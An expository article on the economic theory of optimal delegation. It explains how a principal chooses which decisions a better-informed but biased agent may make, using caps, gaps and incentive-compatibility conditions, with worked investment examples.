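# Optimal delegation sets: how much choice to leave to a better-informed agent with different aims

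## The problem: using an agent's knowledge without paying for it

In economic theory, the optimal delegation problem concerns a principal who has authority over a decision but lacks the facts needed to make it well, and an agent who has those facts but somewhat different aims. She cannot pay him to act in her interest, but she can fix in advance which decisions she will accept and let him choose among them. The problem is to determine how wide this set of decisions should be and what shape it should have. *Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) lists applications that include tariff caps, fiscal rules, the regulation of firms and bargaining under the threat of a veto.

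*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case, in which a firm is taking an established line of business into a new market. Headquarters keeps authority over how much to invest, but the local manager sees market conditions and knows better how much expansion they warrant. The manager also likes empire-building, so he tends to want larger investments than headquarters does. The paper cites practitioners' writing on capital budgeting, which discusses how project sponsors can gain higher pay and promotion by building a larger business.

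Economists call headquarters the principal and the manager the agent. The principal has authority over the decision and sets which choices are permitted, but does not observe the relevant facts. The agent observes them and picks one of the permitted choices. The state θ is a number representing the facts, here the strength of the local market, and the decision y is the amount invested. In each state, the principal's ideal decision is y_P(θ) and the agent's is y_A(θ). Both rise with θ, since both parties want to invest more in a stronger market. The agent's bias is the difference between the two ideals, b(θ) = y_A(θ) − y_P(θ).

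For example, suppose θ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and investment is measured in units of ten million euros. Headquarters wants to invest exactly θ, so in state 0.4 its ideal is four million euros. The manager always wants to invest two million more, so his ideal is θ + 0.2 and his bias is 0.2 in every state.

Most of the literature measures each party's dissatisfaction by quadratic loss, the squared distance between the decision taken and that party's ideal. The principal loses (y − y_P(θ))² and the agent loses (y − y_A(θ))². A miss of two million is therefore four times as bad as a miss of one million, and very small misses hardly matter. Quadratic loss also makes the agent's behaviour easy to predict, because he takes the permitted decision nearest his own ideal.

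### Why the principal cannot simply pay

Payments would solve the problem in this example. Suppose the manager values one unit of money the same as one unit of loss, and headquarters charges his budget 2b for every unit invested. He then minimises (y − θ − b)² + 2by. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(y − θ − b) + 2b = 0, or y = θ, which is what headquarters wants in every state. Headquarters does not need to learn the state, and it can return the average charge as a lump sum.

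The theory of delegation excludes this remedy by assumption. Amador and colleagues describe the absence of contingent transfers as a defining feature of the problem. Contingent transfers are payments that vary with what the agent does or reports. The model does allow a fixed salary, which doesn't affect the manager's choice because he receives the same amount whatever he chooses.

The assumption is plainly right in many settings. In *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, Anesi and Seidmann (2011) treat a judge as the principal and a jury as the agent. The judge's instructions limit the verdicts the jury may reach, and nobody would propose paying jurors according to the verdict. In *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025) mention public regulators who can only accept or reject what private firms propose, and investors whose advisers have no contractual stake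 in the investors' returns. In *Optimal Sequential Delegation*, Kováč and Krähmer (2013) add that commissions often bias such advisers towards particular funds, and they also list politicians and lobbyists, patients and doctors, and clients and advocates. The assumption is hardest to defend inside a firm, where bonuses are common. There it means that no bonus scheme is precise enough to cancel the manager's preference for size.

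### Choosing a set

Without payments, the principal chooses a delegation set D, the set of decisions from which she lets the agent choose. Write y_D(θ) for the member of D nearest to y_A(θ), which is the decision the agent will take in state θ. Let F be the cumulative distribution of the state, so that F(θ) is the probability of a state no higher than θ, and let f be its density. The principal's problem is then to choose D so as to minimise

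E[(y_D(θ) − y_P(θ))²] = ∫ (y_D(θ) − y_P(θ))² f(θ) dθ.

The formula assumes that D is closed, so that a nearest member always exists, and that an agent choosing between two equally near decisions takes the one the principal prefers. Economists usually remove decisions the agent would never pick before comparing sets, since those decisions don't affect the outcome.

The two extremes are full discretion, a set that contains the agent's ideal decision in every state, and no delegation, a set with a single decision, which leaves the agent's information unused. An intermediate option is interval delegation, which permits every decision between a floor and a cap, either of which may be absent. For example, "invest up to eight million" sets only a cap. A set may also have a gap, a range of intermediate decisions that the principal forbids while allowing decisions on both sides of it. Or it may be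 a short list, as when hospitals make volunteers choose among predetermined shifts, an example Amador and colleagues take from earlier work.

The choice is hard because the same set applies in every state. Headquarters would like to allow an investment of eight million in a strong market and forbid it in a weak one, but it cannot see which market it is in. If it allows the investment at all, the agent can also make it when the market is weak.

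### Why a set is all the principal needs

By letting the manager choose from a well-chosen list of permitted decisions, headquarters can achieve anything it could with a procedure that turns the manager's answers into a definite decision. This is true even of more elaborate procedures, such as asking for a market report and applying a formula to it, holding several rounds of hearings, or having the manager fill in a long questionnaire.

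In a simple procedure, headquarters asks the manager whether the market is weak, fair or strong, and promises to invest two, five or eight million accordingly. In state 0.4 the manager's ideal is six million, so he answers "fair", because five is closer to six than eight is. In state 0.5 his ideal is seven million, so he answers "strong", because eight is now closer. He ignores what the words mean and picks the amount he likes best, exactly as he would if headquarters had let him choose from the set {0.2, 0.5, 0.8} and asked nothing.

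The same reasoning applies to any procedure the principal uses to question the agent. Each complete set of answers leads to one decision, and D is the set of all decisions that can be reached this way. An agent who knows the procedure can get any decision in D, and no other, by choosing his answers. In each state he therefore gets his favourite decision in D, so the principal would get the same result by letting him choose from D directly.

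The argument also works in reverse. For any set D, the agent's choice from D in each state defines a decision rule, a function from states to decisions. Suppose the principal announces that she will ask the agent for the state and carry out the decision this rule prescribes for his answer. If he tells the truth, he gets his favourite member of D. If he lies, he gets the decision he would have chosen in a different state, which is also in D, so he cannot like it more.

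A rule y(θ) with this property is incentive-compatible, which means that no "type" (economists' word for the agent in a particular state) gains by acting as though the state were different. With quadratic loss, the condition is that |y(θ) − y_A(θ)| ≤ |y(θ′) − y_A(θ)| for every true state θ and every other state θ′ that the agent might report. Choosing the best set is therefore equivalent to choosing the best incentive-compatible rule. A principal would announce the set, but the rule is often easier to handle in proofs, and Amador and colleagues write the problem that way. Types pool when they all take the same decision, as every type above state 0.45 does with the three-item list, and separate when each takes his own ideal decision.

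Many plausible rules fail the test. Suppose headquarters asks the manager for the state and promises to invest the amount it would want in the state he reports. In state 0.4, the manager reports 0.6 to get the six million he wants. In any state above 0.8, he reports 1, the highest report available. The rule is therefore equivalent to letting the manager invest any amount up to ten million, even though headquarters appears to keep control.

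This equivalence is called the taxation principle, because tax theorists use the same reasoning to replace a scheme of truthful reports with a published schedule from which taxpayers choose. Kováč and Krähmer credit the version without payments to the economist Bengt Holmström and call it his delegation principle. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) state in *Optimal delegation* that when the principal cannot commit to contingent transfers, the contracting problem reduces to committing to a set of decisions.

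The equivalence with a fixed set holds only if the procedure is deterministic. If the principal could answer a report with a lottery over decisions, the agent would be choosing among lotteries, and a set of decisions would not describe everything she can offer. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) notes that work on optimal delegation usually rules lotteries out.

### What discretion buys and what it costs

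*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) describes the trade-off central to every version of the problem. The principal can use the agent's information only by giving him discretion, but the agent can use that discretion to pursue his own aims.

In the running example, if headquarters fixes one amount y for all states, its expected loss is the variance of its own ideal plus the squared distance between y and the average ideal. It does best by fixing the average, five million, which leaves only the variance, 1/12 or about 0.083. Headquarters loses this much by ignoring what the manager knows. Under full discretion, the manager overshoots by 0.2 in every state, and headquarters loses 0.2² = 0.04, about half as much as with the fixed budget. With a bias of 0.4, headquarters loses 0.16 under full discretion, so the fixed budget is better. The two are equally good when the bias is 1/√12, or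 about 0.29.

Neither extreme is the best available, though. With a bias of 0.2, the list of two, five or eight million gives an expected loss of about 0.034, lower than under full discretion, even though it forbids almost every amount. In the strongest markets, the manager can no longer go above eight million. In some middling markets, the limited choice also brings him down towards what headquarters wants. In state 0.4, for example, he would like six million but settles for five. The list still works poorly in other states. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) restates the classical result that the best set for this example is every decision up to a cap.

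### Constant and state-dependent bias

The example assumed that the manager's ideal investment exceeds headquarters' by the same amount in weak markets and strong ones. This is called constant bias. On a graph of investment against the state, the two parties' ideals are parallel lines, with the manager's above headquarters'. The parties agree on how much investment should respond to news and disagree only about its level.

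With state-dependent bias, the vertical distance between the lines varies with θ, and the lines may cross. Suppose headquarters still wants θ, but a cautious manager wants 0.25 + 0.5θ. His line starts above headquarters' line, crosses it at θ = 0.5 and ends below it. He invests 0.25 too much in the weakest market and 0.25 too little in the strongest, and his average bias is zero. McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026), in *Prior-Free Delegation*, call such an agent conservative, because his ideal stays closer than the principal's to the point where the two agree. An excitable manager who wants 1.5θ − 0.25 has a steeper line than headquarters and, from the principal's point of view, overreacts to changes in the state.

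The shape of the best set depends heavily on this distinction. A cap helps when the manager always wants to invest more than headquarters does, but with the conservative manager it would forbid large investments in the very markets where headquarters wants them.

Papers differ in whose ideal includes the bias, though the disagreement is the same. Kováč and Krähmer, for instance, set the agent's ideal equal to the state and the principal's ideal lower by b.

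### Where the problem came from

Holmström first posed the problem in his doctoral dissertation, *On Incentives and Control in Organizations*. He submitted it to Stanford in December 1977, according to the first-page note in Holmstrom (1979), his paper on moral hazard. A Northwestern University discussion paper, *On The Theory of Delegation*, followed in 1980, and a book chapter with the same title in 1984. Later authors date the work to 1977, 1980, 1984 or sometimes 1978, so citations with different years may refer to the same line of research.

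Holmström found conditions under which a single interval is the best delegation set. According to Hajiaghayi and Shin's summary, he also showed that the agent's discretion grows as the agent's preferences come closer to the principal's. Ball and Gao credit him with proving that an interval is optimal in the running example above, where the state is uniformly distributed, losses are quadratic and the bias is constant.

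### What the standard model takes for granted

The principal must be able to commit to accepting any decision she has permitted. Suppose headquarters permits any investment and the manager picks six million. Knowing his bias, headquarters infers that the state is 0.4 and would now rather invest four million. If it could overrule him, he would foresee this and choose differently, and his choice would no longer reveal that the state is 0.4. Anesi and Seidmann compare delegation with a game of pure advice, and the two are equivalent if the recipient of the advice moves first and commits to a response to every message. Without that commitment, the principal has only advice she may not be able to trust. To commit, she must be able to observe the decision and enforce the limits on it, even though she never observes the state.

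The principal must also know how likely the different states are. The distribution F enters the formula directly, since a restriction that hurts in strong markets and helps in weak ones is worth having only if weak markets are common enough. When a firm enters a new market, headquarters has little experience of the place and may have no sound basis for saying how often each kind of market will occur. The example was chosen for this reason.

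The model also requires headquarters to know the manager's bias. Headquarters does not know which state the manager has seen, but it knows what he would want in each one. In practice, a principal may have a fair idea of which way an agent leans but a much poorer idea of how far.

Finally, the agent in the standard model is informed from the start, without any effort. Ball and Gao point out that agents often have to work to become informed, as when managers gather information about their employees' performance or advisers do research before advising. An agent who expects to have little say in the decision has little reason to do that work.

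## How an agent chooses from a restricted set

Once headquarters has announced which investments it will accept, the manager chooses the one he likes best among them. The delegation set D and his ideal decision y_A(θ) therefore determine the decision in every state. Headquarters' own ideal matters only when it compares one delegation set with another.

Labelling each state by the agent's ideal decision, so that y_A(θ) = θ, simplifies the arithmetic. In state 0.6, for example, the manager wants to invest six million euros, whatever headquarters would want. The relabelling is harmless because the agent's ideal decision rises with the state, so no two states get the same label. As before, θ lies between 0 and 1.

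### A set with a gap

Suppose headquarters accepts only investments of up to four million or from eight to ten million. The delegation set is D = [0, 0.4] ∪ [0.8, 1]. In state 0.3 the manager wants to invest three million, which is allowed, so he does. In state 0.5 he wants five million, which is forbidden. Four million is one million from his ideal and eight million is three million from it, so under quadratic loss he chooses four. In state 0.7 he wants seven million, and eight is closer. He switches from four to eight in state 0.6, when his ideal is at the midpoint of the gap.

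| State | Decision | Change from the agent's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | θ | none |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 | down, by up to 0.2 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 | up, by up to 0.2 |
| 0.8 to 1 | θ | none |

As the market gets stronger, investment rises steadily to four million and stays there until state 0.6, where it doubles. It doesn't change again until state 0.8. The manager's loss is greatest at the jump, where it is 0.2² = 0.04. If all states are equally likely, his average loss from the gap is 0.4³/12, or about 0.005. This average loss grows with the cube of the gap's width, so a gap half as wide would cause an eighth of the loss.

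The manager is indifferent in state 0.6 itself. This hardly matters if the state has a density, because any single state then has probability zero. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2019) relies on the same fact for a much broader class of preferences, under which the agent has a single best choice in almost every state. Ties could matter more to a principal who judges a set by its worst state, but He and colleagues find that their main result holds even if the agent breaks ties against her.

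Under the midpoint rule, a gap can also serve as a hurdle. He and colleagues give the example of a dean who lets a department make a standard salary offer, or a much higher one for an exceptional candidate. Suppose the standard offer is 100,000 euros and the higher range starts at 130,000. A department that would like to offer 110,000 makes the standard offer, and it chooses the higher range only when its ideal offer exceeds 115,000. In general, to keep an agent with ideal t at a lower decision y₁, the principal must forbid everything between y₁ and 2t − y₁.

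A permitted decision can affect behaviour even if it is not ideal for any type. If D consists of 0.4 and 1.3, the midpoint is 0.85, so every type above 0.85 takes 1.3, although none of them has an ideal decision above 1. A principal who considers only decisions that are ideal for some type may therefore overlook useful sets.

### Why a higher state never leads to a lower decision

In the example, the decision sometimes stays the same as the state rises, but it never falls. This is true of every delegation set. Take two states θ > θ′, and let y and y′ be the decisions the agent takes in them. Since he could have taken either decision in either state, his choices imply that

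(y − θ)² ≤ (y′ − θ)² and (y′ − θ′)² ≤ (y − θ′)².

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the squares leaves (θ − θ′)(y − y′) ≥ 0. The first factor is positive, so y cannot be smaller than y′. *Continuity in Mechanism Design without Transfers* (Martimort and Semenov, 2006) uses this argument as the first step in describing all incentive-compatible rules. The argument works for any loss under which a higher state makes higher decisions more attractive relative to lower ones.

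It follows that if two types take the same decision, every type between them takes it too, so a pool is always an unbroken range of states. It also follows that no set can make the manager invest less in exactly those markets where the manager wants to invest more. If headquarters wanted that pattern, it could do no better than fix a single amount.

*Optimal Contingent Delegation* (Gan, Hu and Weng, 2022) extends this kind of choice to a firm with two division managers whose decisions headquarters wants to coordinate. Each manager cares only about the decision for his own division, and the set he may choose from depends on what the other manager reports. His own report cannot change that set, so he picks the permitted decision nearest his ideal.

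### Stretches of pooling and separation

A rule can fail to be incentive-compatible even if the decision it prescribes never falls as the reported state rises. Under the earlier promise to invest whatever headquarters would want in the reported state, investment rises with the report, but the manager still gains by exaggerating.

The same problem arises wherever a rule rises smoothly without giving the agent his ideal. If type θ acts like some nearby type θ′, his loss is (y(θ′) − θ)². For honesty to be his best policy, a small change in θ′ must not reduce this loss, which means that

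(y(θ) − θ) · dy/dθ = 0

wherever the rule has a derivative. Either the agent gets his ideal decision, or the rule is flat and a small lie changes nothing.

*Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) gives the general description, as part of a study of how an uninformed decision maker can get information from an interested party without paying for it. An incentive-compatible rule consists of stretches of states on which types pool and stretches on which they separate. Amador and colleagues call these rules "escalators and stairs", because on a graph the separating stretches climb smoothly and the jumps between pools look like steps. They restate the result for rules with a finite number of stretches, which excludes some unusual sets, such as 0 together with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, that would produce an endless series of steps.

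The type at the boundary between two pools, with decisions y₁ < y₂, must be indifferent between those decisions. With quadratic loss, the boundary is therefore at (y₁ + y₂)/2. The rule must be continuous where a pool meets a separating stretch, so the pooled decision must be the boundary type's ideal. In the example, the rule is continuous at states 0.4 and 0.8, and the type at 0.6 is indifferent.

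The agent's choice can therefore jump only between two pools, so a principal who wants a gap between separating stretches must accept a pool at each edge of the gap.

Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk give an example in which the indifference condition prevents the principal from getting the decisions she wants. She wants the decision to be 1/6 in states below 1/3 and 2/3 in states above it. If she permits only those two decisions, the agent switches at their midpoint, 5/12, and so chooses 1/6 in states between 1/3 and 5/12, where she wants 2/3. She could lower the switch point to 1/3 by replacing 2/3 with 1/2, but then the agent would choose 1/2 in the higher states instead of the 2/3 she wants.

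If each state is labelled by the principal's ideal θ, so that the agent's ideal is θ + b, the boundary lies at (y₁ + y₂)/2 − b. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, use this formula for a manager choosing from a short menu of projects. For the earlier list of two, five or eight million with a bias of 0.2, the agent switches at states 0.15 and 0.45.

Once the stretches are set, the matching conditions leave the principal little choice. Amador and colleagues prove that if at least one stretch separates, the boundaries and the choice of which stretches pool determine the whole rule. If every stretch pools, the principal can also choose the lowest decision, which then determines the others. For example, if she wants three pools with boundaries at 1/3 and 2/3 and sets the lowest decision at 1/6, the other two must be 1/2 and 5/6. If she raises the lowest decision to 0.2, she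 has to lower the middle one to about 0.47 and raise the highest to about 0.87 to keep the same boundaries.

### Why the two conditions are necessary and sufficient

If either condition fails, some type near the boundary gains by imitating a neighbour. Suppose a rule jumped from 0.4 to 0.8 at state 0.55. Types just above 0.55 would have to take 0.8, but they could get 0.4, which is closer to what they want, by imitating types just below the boundary. Or suppose a separating stretch ended at state 0.4 and the next pool took 0.45. A type just above 0.4 could then get almost exactly his ideal by imitating a type just below it.

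Amador and colleagues prove the result for a wider class of preferences. The agent's payoff in their model is θy + h(y), where h is a strictly concave function, meaning that its slope falls as y rises. Quadratic loss is the case h(y) = −y²/2, because θy − y²/2 differs from −(y − θ)²/2 only by θ²/2, which the agent cannot influence. If U(θ) is the payoff of type θ under the rule, incentive compatibility is equivalent to a rule that never falls together with

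U(θ) = U(θ₀) + ∫ y(t) dt, integrating from θ₀ to θ,

for every starting state θ₀. A small rise in the state adds y to the payoff for each unit of the rise. The accompanying change in the agent's choice adds nothing at first order, because he was already choosing his best option.

The formula implies that U is continuous even where the decision jumps. At a jump between pools, both decisions must therefore give the boundary type the same payoff. In the example, type 0.6 gets 0.24 − 0.08 = 0.16 from decision 0.4 and 0.48 − 0.32 = 0.16 from decision 0.8. At the end of a separating stretch, the boundary type must get his highest possible payoff, which only his ideal decision gives him.

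To show that the conditions are sufficient, we check that no type wants to deviate. Types on separating stretches already have their ideal. The highest type that pools at 0.4 is 0.6, who is indifferent between 0.4 and 0.8 and likes anything above 0.8 less. Lower types in the pool have less to gain from a high decision than he does, so none of them wants to move up. None wants to move down either, because type 0.4 has his ideal and the types above him have even less reason to choose a lower decision. The same check works for any pool.

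The matching conditions still hold when the loss function changes, but the agent may not choose the nearer edge of a gap. With h(y) = −y³/3 for non-negative decisions, overshooting is worse than undershooting by the same amount, and the agent's ideal becomes √θ. If the set has a gap between 0.4 and 0.8, he is indifferent between the two edges when his ideal is about 0.611. An agent with an ideal of 0.605 therefore chooses 0.4, even though 0.8 is slightly nearer.

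Both conditions depend on a continuum of types. If only states 0.4 and 0.8 can occur, a set containing 0.3 and 0.7 gives neither type his ideal, yet both strictly prefer the decision they take, because there is no type in between who would be indifferent. Anesi and Seidmann find that when the number of states is finite, the agent never takes his ideal decision under an optimal set. In all but the highest states, he is indifferent between his decision and the next one up. This indifference arises because the principal has chosen the set optimally, whereas with a continuum of types any set that produces a jump produces an indifferent type.

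### Rules without jumps

A continuous incentive-compatible rule has at most one separating stretch, since two of them would need a jump somewhere between them. Martimort and Semenov write every such rule in the form

y(θ) = min{cap, max{θ, floor}}.

The agent takes his ideal if it lies between the floor and the cap, and the nearer limit otherwise. If the floor and the cap coincide, there is a single decision and no delegation. Considering only interval sets means considering only continuous rules. Some applied work assumes continuity to make the analysis easier. But this can exclude the best rule, which Melumad and Shibano showed has a jump when the two parties disagree enough.

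Rules with jumps are possible under quadratic loss because agents with the same ideal decision rank all decisions in the same way. A 1980 result by Hervé Moulin rules jumps out for a wider range of preferences. As Martimort and Semenov explain, Moulin required only that each agent have a single most preferred decision and like others less the further they lie from it on either side. Two agents could then share an ideal of 0.55 but differ in how much they mind overshooting, so that one prefers 0.4 and the other 0.8, and no rule based on the ideal alone could suit both.

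### How each restriction changes behaviour

If the agent starts with full discretion, a cap at 0.8 lowers the choices of all types above 0.8 to 0.8, and a floor at 0.2 raises the choices of all types below 0.2 to 0.2. Neither affects other types. Headquarters can therefore set a cap by considering only the strongest markets, as long as the cap stays above the floor.

A gap in the allowed decisions lowers the agent's choice in some states and raises it in others. For example, forbidding decisions between 0.4 and 0.8 lowers investment in states from 0.4 to 0.6 and raises it in states from 0.6 to 0.8. Average investment stays the same if the states inside the gap are equally likely, and falls if those in the lower half are more likely. Whether the principal gains also depends on how the agent's bias varies across the gap.

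Moving one edge of a gap also has mixed effects. Suppose headquarters raises the upper edge from 0.8 to 0.9, which shifts the jump from 0.6 to 0.65. Types between 0.6 and 0.65 now invest four million instead of eight. Types between 0.65 and 0.9 all invest nine million, more than any of them did before.

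## Constant bias: why the answer is often a cap

In the standard case, headquarters again wants to invest y_P(θ) = θ, the manager always wants to invest θ + b with b positive, and every state θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If b is below one half, the best delegation set allows every decision up to 1 − b. With the bias of 0.2 from the earlier examples, headquarters should let the manager invest any amount up to eight million euros.

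### Finding the best cap

Full discretion cannot be best, because it lets the manager invest up to twelve million although headquarters never wants more than ten. A cap at ten million would change his choice only in states above 0.8, and headquarters would gain in each of them. Alonso and Matouschek use this argument in *Relational Delegation* to show that full discretion is never optimal when the agent has a constant upward bias.

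To find out how low the cap should go, call it c. The manager takes his ideal decision as long as θ + b is no higher than c, so the cap binds for types above the cutoff θ̂ = c − b. Each type below the cutoff costs the principal b², and each type above it costs her (c − θ)². Her expected loss is therefore

L = b²θ̂ + ∫ (θ̂ + b − θ)² dθ, integrating from θ̂ to 1.

Raising the cap slightly also raises the cutoff, but this has no direct effect on the loss, because the type at the cutoff takes θ̂ + b either way. Only the effect on the types already at the cap remains:

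dL/dθ̂ = 2 ∫ (θ̂ + b − θ) dθ, again from θ̂ to 1.

This is zero when the cap θ̂ + b equals the average state between θ̂ and 1, which is (1 + θ̂)/2. Solving gives θ̂ = 1 − 2b and c = 1 − b.

Types below the cutoff then contribute b²(1 − 2b) to the loss. Types above it miss the principal's ideal by amounts ranging from b too much to b too little, and contribute 2b³/3. The total is b² − (4/3)b³. For a bias of 0.2 this is about 0.029, compared with 0.034 for the list of two, five or eight million and 0.04 for full discretion.

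As the bias grows, the cutoff falls, reaching zero at b = 1/2. Every type then takes the same decision, 1/2, and the principal loses 1/12. A larger bias doesn't increase her loss, since she no longer uses the agent's information.

| Bias | Best cap | Cutoff type | Loss with cap | Loss with full discretion | Loss with no delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 | 0.0833 |
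| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.0417 | 0.0625 | 0.0833 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0747 | 0.1600 | 0.0833 |

When the bias is small, most of the benefit comes from delegating at all. The cap reduces the remaining loss by only 13% at b = 0.1, but by a third at b = 0.25. Even at b = 0.4, a cap of six million gives a loss about a tenth lower than a fixed budget does.

Even the best cap almost never gives headquarters the investment it wants. With a bias of 0.2, the manager invests too much in every state below 0.8 and too little in every state above it. Alonso and Matouschek describe this as allowing agents to overspend on small projects and underspend on large ones. A floor would not help, because it would raise investment in weak markets, where the manager already invests too much.

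### Why no other set does better

The calculation above compares caps only with other caps. According to Alonso and Matouschek, Holmström also considered only interval sets, and Melumad and Shibano solved the uniform case without that restriction. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* gives a short proof that also shows why a cap works.

Let e be the difference between the decision a type takes and his own ideal. The principal's error is then e + b, and her loss is

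(e + b)² = b² + 2be + e².

The principal loses b² when a type gets his ideal, and more when he has to go above it. She can lose less than b² only on types she holds below their ideal.

When all states are equally likely, a gap pushes some types up by as much as it holds others down, so the 2be terms cancel over the gap. The remaining e² terms add g³/12 to the principal's expected loss, where g is the gap's width. If the gap begins below the lowest type's ideal, some of the types it would have held down don't exist, which is worse for her.

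At the top of the range, the principal can make types choose less than they want without making any type choose more. Let κ be the highest permitted decision that does not exceed 1 + b, the highest type's ideal. When a type wants more than κ but takes κ, the principal's loss is (κ − θ)². Averaged over all other types, her loss is at least b². Her expected loss is therefore at least the average, over all states, of the smaller of (κ − θ)² and b².

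The first of these is smaller only in states within b of κ. The lower limit on the principal's loss is smallest when all of these states, from κ − b to κ + b, lie between 0 and 1, and it then equals b² − (4/3)b³. A cap at 1 − b achieves this limit because it binds in the states from 1 − 2b to 1. If b exceeds 1/2, the range is too wide to fit between 0 and 1, and the limit is lowest at κ = 1/2, where it equals the 1/12 that she loses with no delegation.

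### When some states are more likely than others

The condition for the best cap carries over to other distributions. A small change in the cap affects the decision only in states where the cap binds. All types take the same decision in those states, so the principal wants it to equal her average ideal decision there:

y_A(θ̂) = E[y_P(θ) | θ ≥ θ̂].

Ball and Gao give the first-order condition for the cap in a model where the bias can vary. With constant bias, it becomes θ̂ + b = E[θ | θ ≥ θ̂].

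The best cap may still be worse than a set with a gap. If the density falls as the state rises, a gap reduces average investment, which can outweigh the harm it does in the uniform case. For a small gap of width g, the principal's expected loss rises by approximately

(g³/12) · (f + b f′),

where f and f′ are the density and its slope at the middle of the gap. The first term is the cost of making the decision less responsive to the state, and the second is the effect on average investment. A small gap therefore hurts her if

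f′/f > −1/b.

If this holds in every state, large gaps hurt her too, and a cap is the best set. The cap leaves the agent no choice if b is at least as large as the difference between the average state and the lowest state. The condition on f′/f limits how fast the density can fall, but not how fast it can rise. With a bias of 0.2, for example, the density must fall by less than about 39% whenever the state rises by 0.1. With a bias of 0.1, the limit is about 63%.

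Martimort and Semenov published a sufficient condition of this kind in 2006. In their model the agent wants less than the principal does, so they derive a floor, and their condition limits how fast the density can rise. They show that a jump in the decision cannot be optimal by filling in part of the gap from both edges and checking that the principal gains.

Alonso and Matouschek had an equivalent result in a draft dated December 2004. They show that a cap is optimal if F(θ) + b f(θ) rises throughout the range, and that not delegating is optimal if it falls throughout. The slope of this expression is f + b f′, the same quantity that determines whether a small gap hurts. If the expression rises in some states and falls in others, the principal needs the more general test for gaps described later.

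They illustrate the result with an exponential distribution cut off at 1, whose density is proportional to e^(−θ/β). Here f′/f is −1/β in every state, so a cap is best when the bias is below β, and no delegation is best when it is above. Suppose β is 0.25, which makes weak markets much more common than strong ones. With a bias of 0.2, the best cap is about 5.3 million, compared with eight million when all states are equally likely. With a bias of 0.3, headquarters should fix the budget at about 2.3 million, the average of the budgets it would want across states. If all states were equally likely, it would let the same manager invest up to seven million.

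For any distribution, the limit −1/b becomes easier to satisfy as the bias shrinks. If f′/f is bounded below, any small enough bias satisfies it. Alonso and Matouschek conclude that a cap is optimal for almost all distributions when the bias is small.

### Closer aims earn more discretion

In political science, the "ally principle" is the idea that a principal should favour agents who share her aims. Anesi and Seidmann distinguish two versions. In one, the principal prefers to appoint the less biased of two agents. In the other, she gives the less biased agent more discretion, meaning that his delegation set contains everything in the other agent's set and more. Both versions hold in the uniform case.

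Suppose headquarters replaces a manager whose bias is 0.2 with one whose bias is 0.1, and leaves the cap at eight million. In states below 0.6, the new manager overshoots by one million instead of two. In states from 0.6 to 0.7, the old manager invested eight million, overshooting by one to two million, while the new one overshoots by exactly one million. In states above 0.7, both invest eight million. Headquarters is therefore better off even without adjusting the cap, whatever the distribution of the state.

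The old cap is now too low, though. It binds only in states above 0.7, where headquarters wants 8.5 million on average. If headquarters raises the cap to 8.5 million, it binds only above 0.75, where the average is higher still. The adjustment ends when the cap reaches 9 million and binds above 0.8. A more closely aligned agent therefore gets a higher cap because he reaches any cap only in stronger markets. Ball and Gao get the same result in their more general model with an informed agent, where a larger bias in every state lowers the cap. They also find that the appointment version can fail when the agent has to work to become informed.

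The evidence from politics is mixed. Researchers have compared how much discretion legislators give when one party controls the government and when control is divided, treating divided control as a sign of greater bias. Anesi and Seidmann report that data collected by Huber and Shipan support the principle, but that Volden's evidence does not.

In the uniform case, delegation becomes more valuable when the agent has more private information, in the sense that the range of states widens around the same average. If the range has length ℓ instead of 1, the principal loses b² − 4b³/(3ℓ) with the best cap and ℓ²/12 with no delegation. With a bias of 0.25, doubling the range from 1 to 2 raises the loss with the best cap from 0.042 to 0.052 and the loss with no delegation from 0.083 to 0.333.

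The result is less reliable for other distributions. Alonso and Matouschek point out that spreading out the distribution without changing its average can raise or lower the average state above the cutoff, and so move the cap either way. It can also make the density fall so fast that a cap is no longer optimal.

### Two likely states

*Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example in which a cap is clearly the wrong choice, even though the bias is constant and only 0.1. There are two equally likely states, 1/2 and 1, each labeled by the agent's ideal decision. In the investment example, this means the manager wants to invest five million in a middling market and ten million in a strong one, while headquarters wants four and nine million.

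Headquarters can get exactly what it wants by permitting only two investments, four million and nine million. In a middling market, the manager's preferred amount is one million away from the lower option and four million away from the higher one, so he invests four million. In a strong market, he invests nine million.

No cap can do this, because a cap high enough to allow nine million also allows five, which the manager chooses in a middling market. The best cap is nine million, which gives headquarters a loss of 0.1² = 0.01 in a middling market and zero in a strong one, for an expected loss of 0.005. Adding a floor wouldn't help, since any interval that contains both four and nine million also contains five.

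The example still works when the other states are possible. Jia considers smooth densities that are positive everywhere but increasingly concentrated around the same two states. The loss from the set {0.4, 0.9} approaches zero, while the loss from the best cap approaches 0.005, so the two-item list is better than every cap once the density is concentrated enough. Such densities must fall steeply after the first peak, which the condition f′/f > −1/b rules out.

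The example requires headquarters to know where the likely states are, which limits how fragile it makes the cap look. If the middling market became slightly stronger, headquarters would want a different list. Jia mainly studies a principal who knows only the average state. A later section explains how caps drawn at random can help such a principal.

### A few equally likely states

The two-item list works because the states are far apart compared with the bias. Anesi and Seidmann apply the same idea to any finite number of equally likely, evenly spaced states from 0 to 1. With T states, neighbouring states are 1/(T − 1) apart. If the bias is no more than half this distance, the principal can list her own ideal decisions, and the agent will choose her ideal one in each state.

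With three states, at 0, 1/2 and 1, the list {0, 0.5, 1} gives headquarters its ideal decision in every state for biases up to 0.25. If the bias is 0.3, the manager's ideal in state 0 is 0.3, which is closer to 0.5 than to 0, so he would invest five million when headquarters wants to invest nothing. Headquarters has to change the list so that he is just willing to take the lowest decision in state 0 and the middle one in state 1/2.

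If x is the lowest decision, the middle decision must be 2b − x so that the manager is indifferent between the two in state 0. The highest decision must then be 1 + x so that he is indifferent between it and the middle one in state 1/2. Headquarters misses its ideal by x in the lowest and highest states and by 2b − 1/2 − x in the middle one. It minimises the sum of the squared misses by choosing x = (2/3)b − 1/6. For a bias of 0.3, the best list is approximately {0.03, 0.57, 1.03}.

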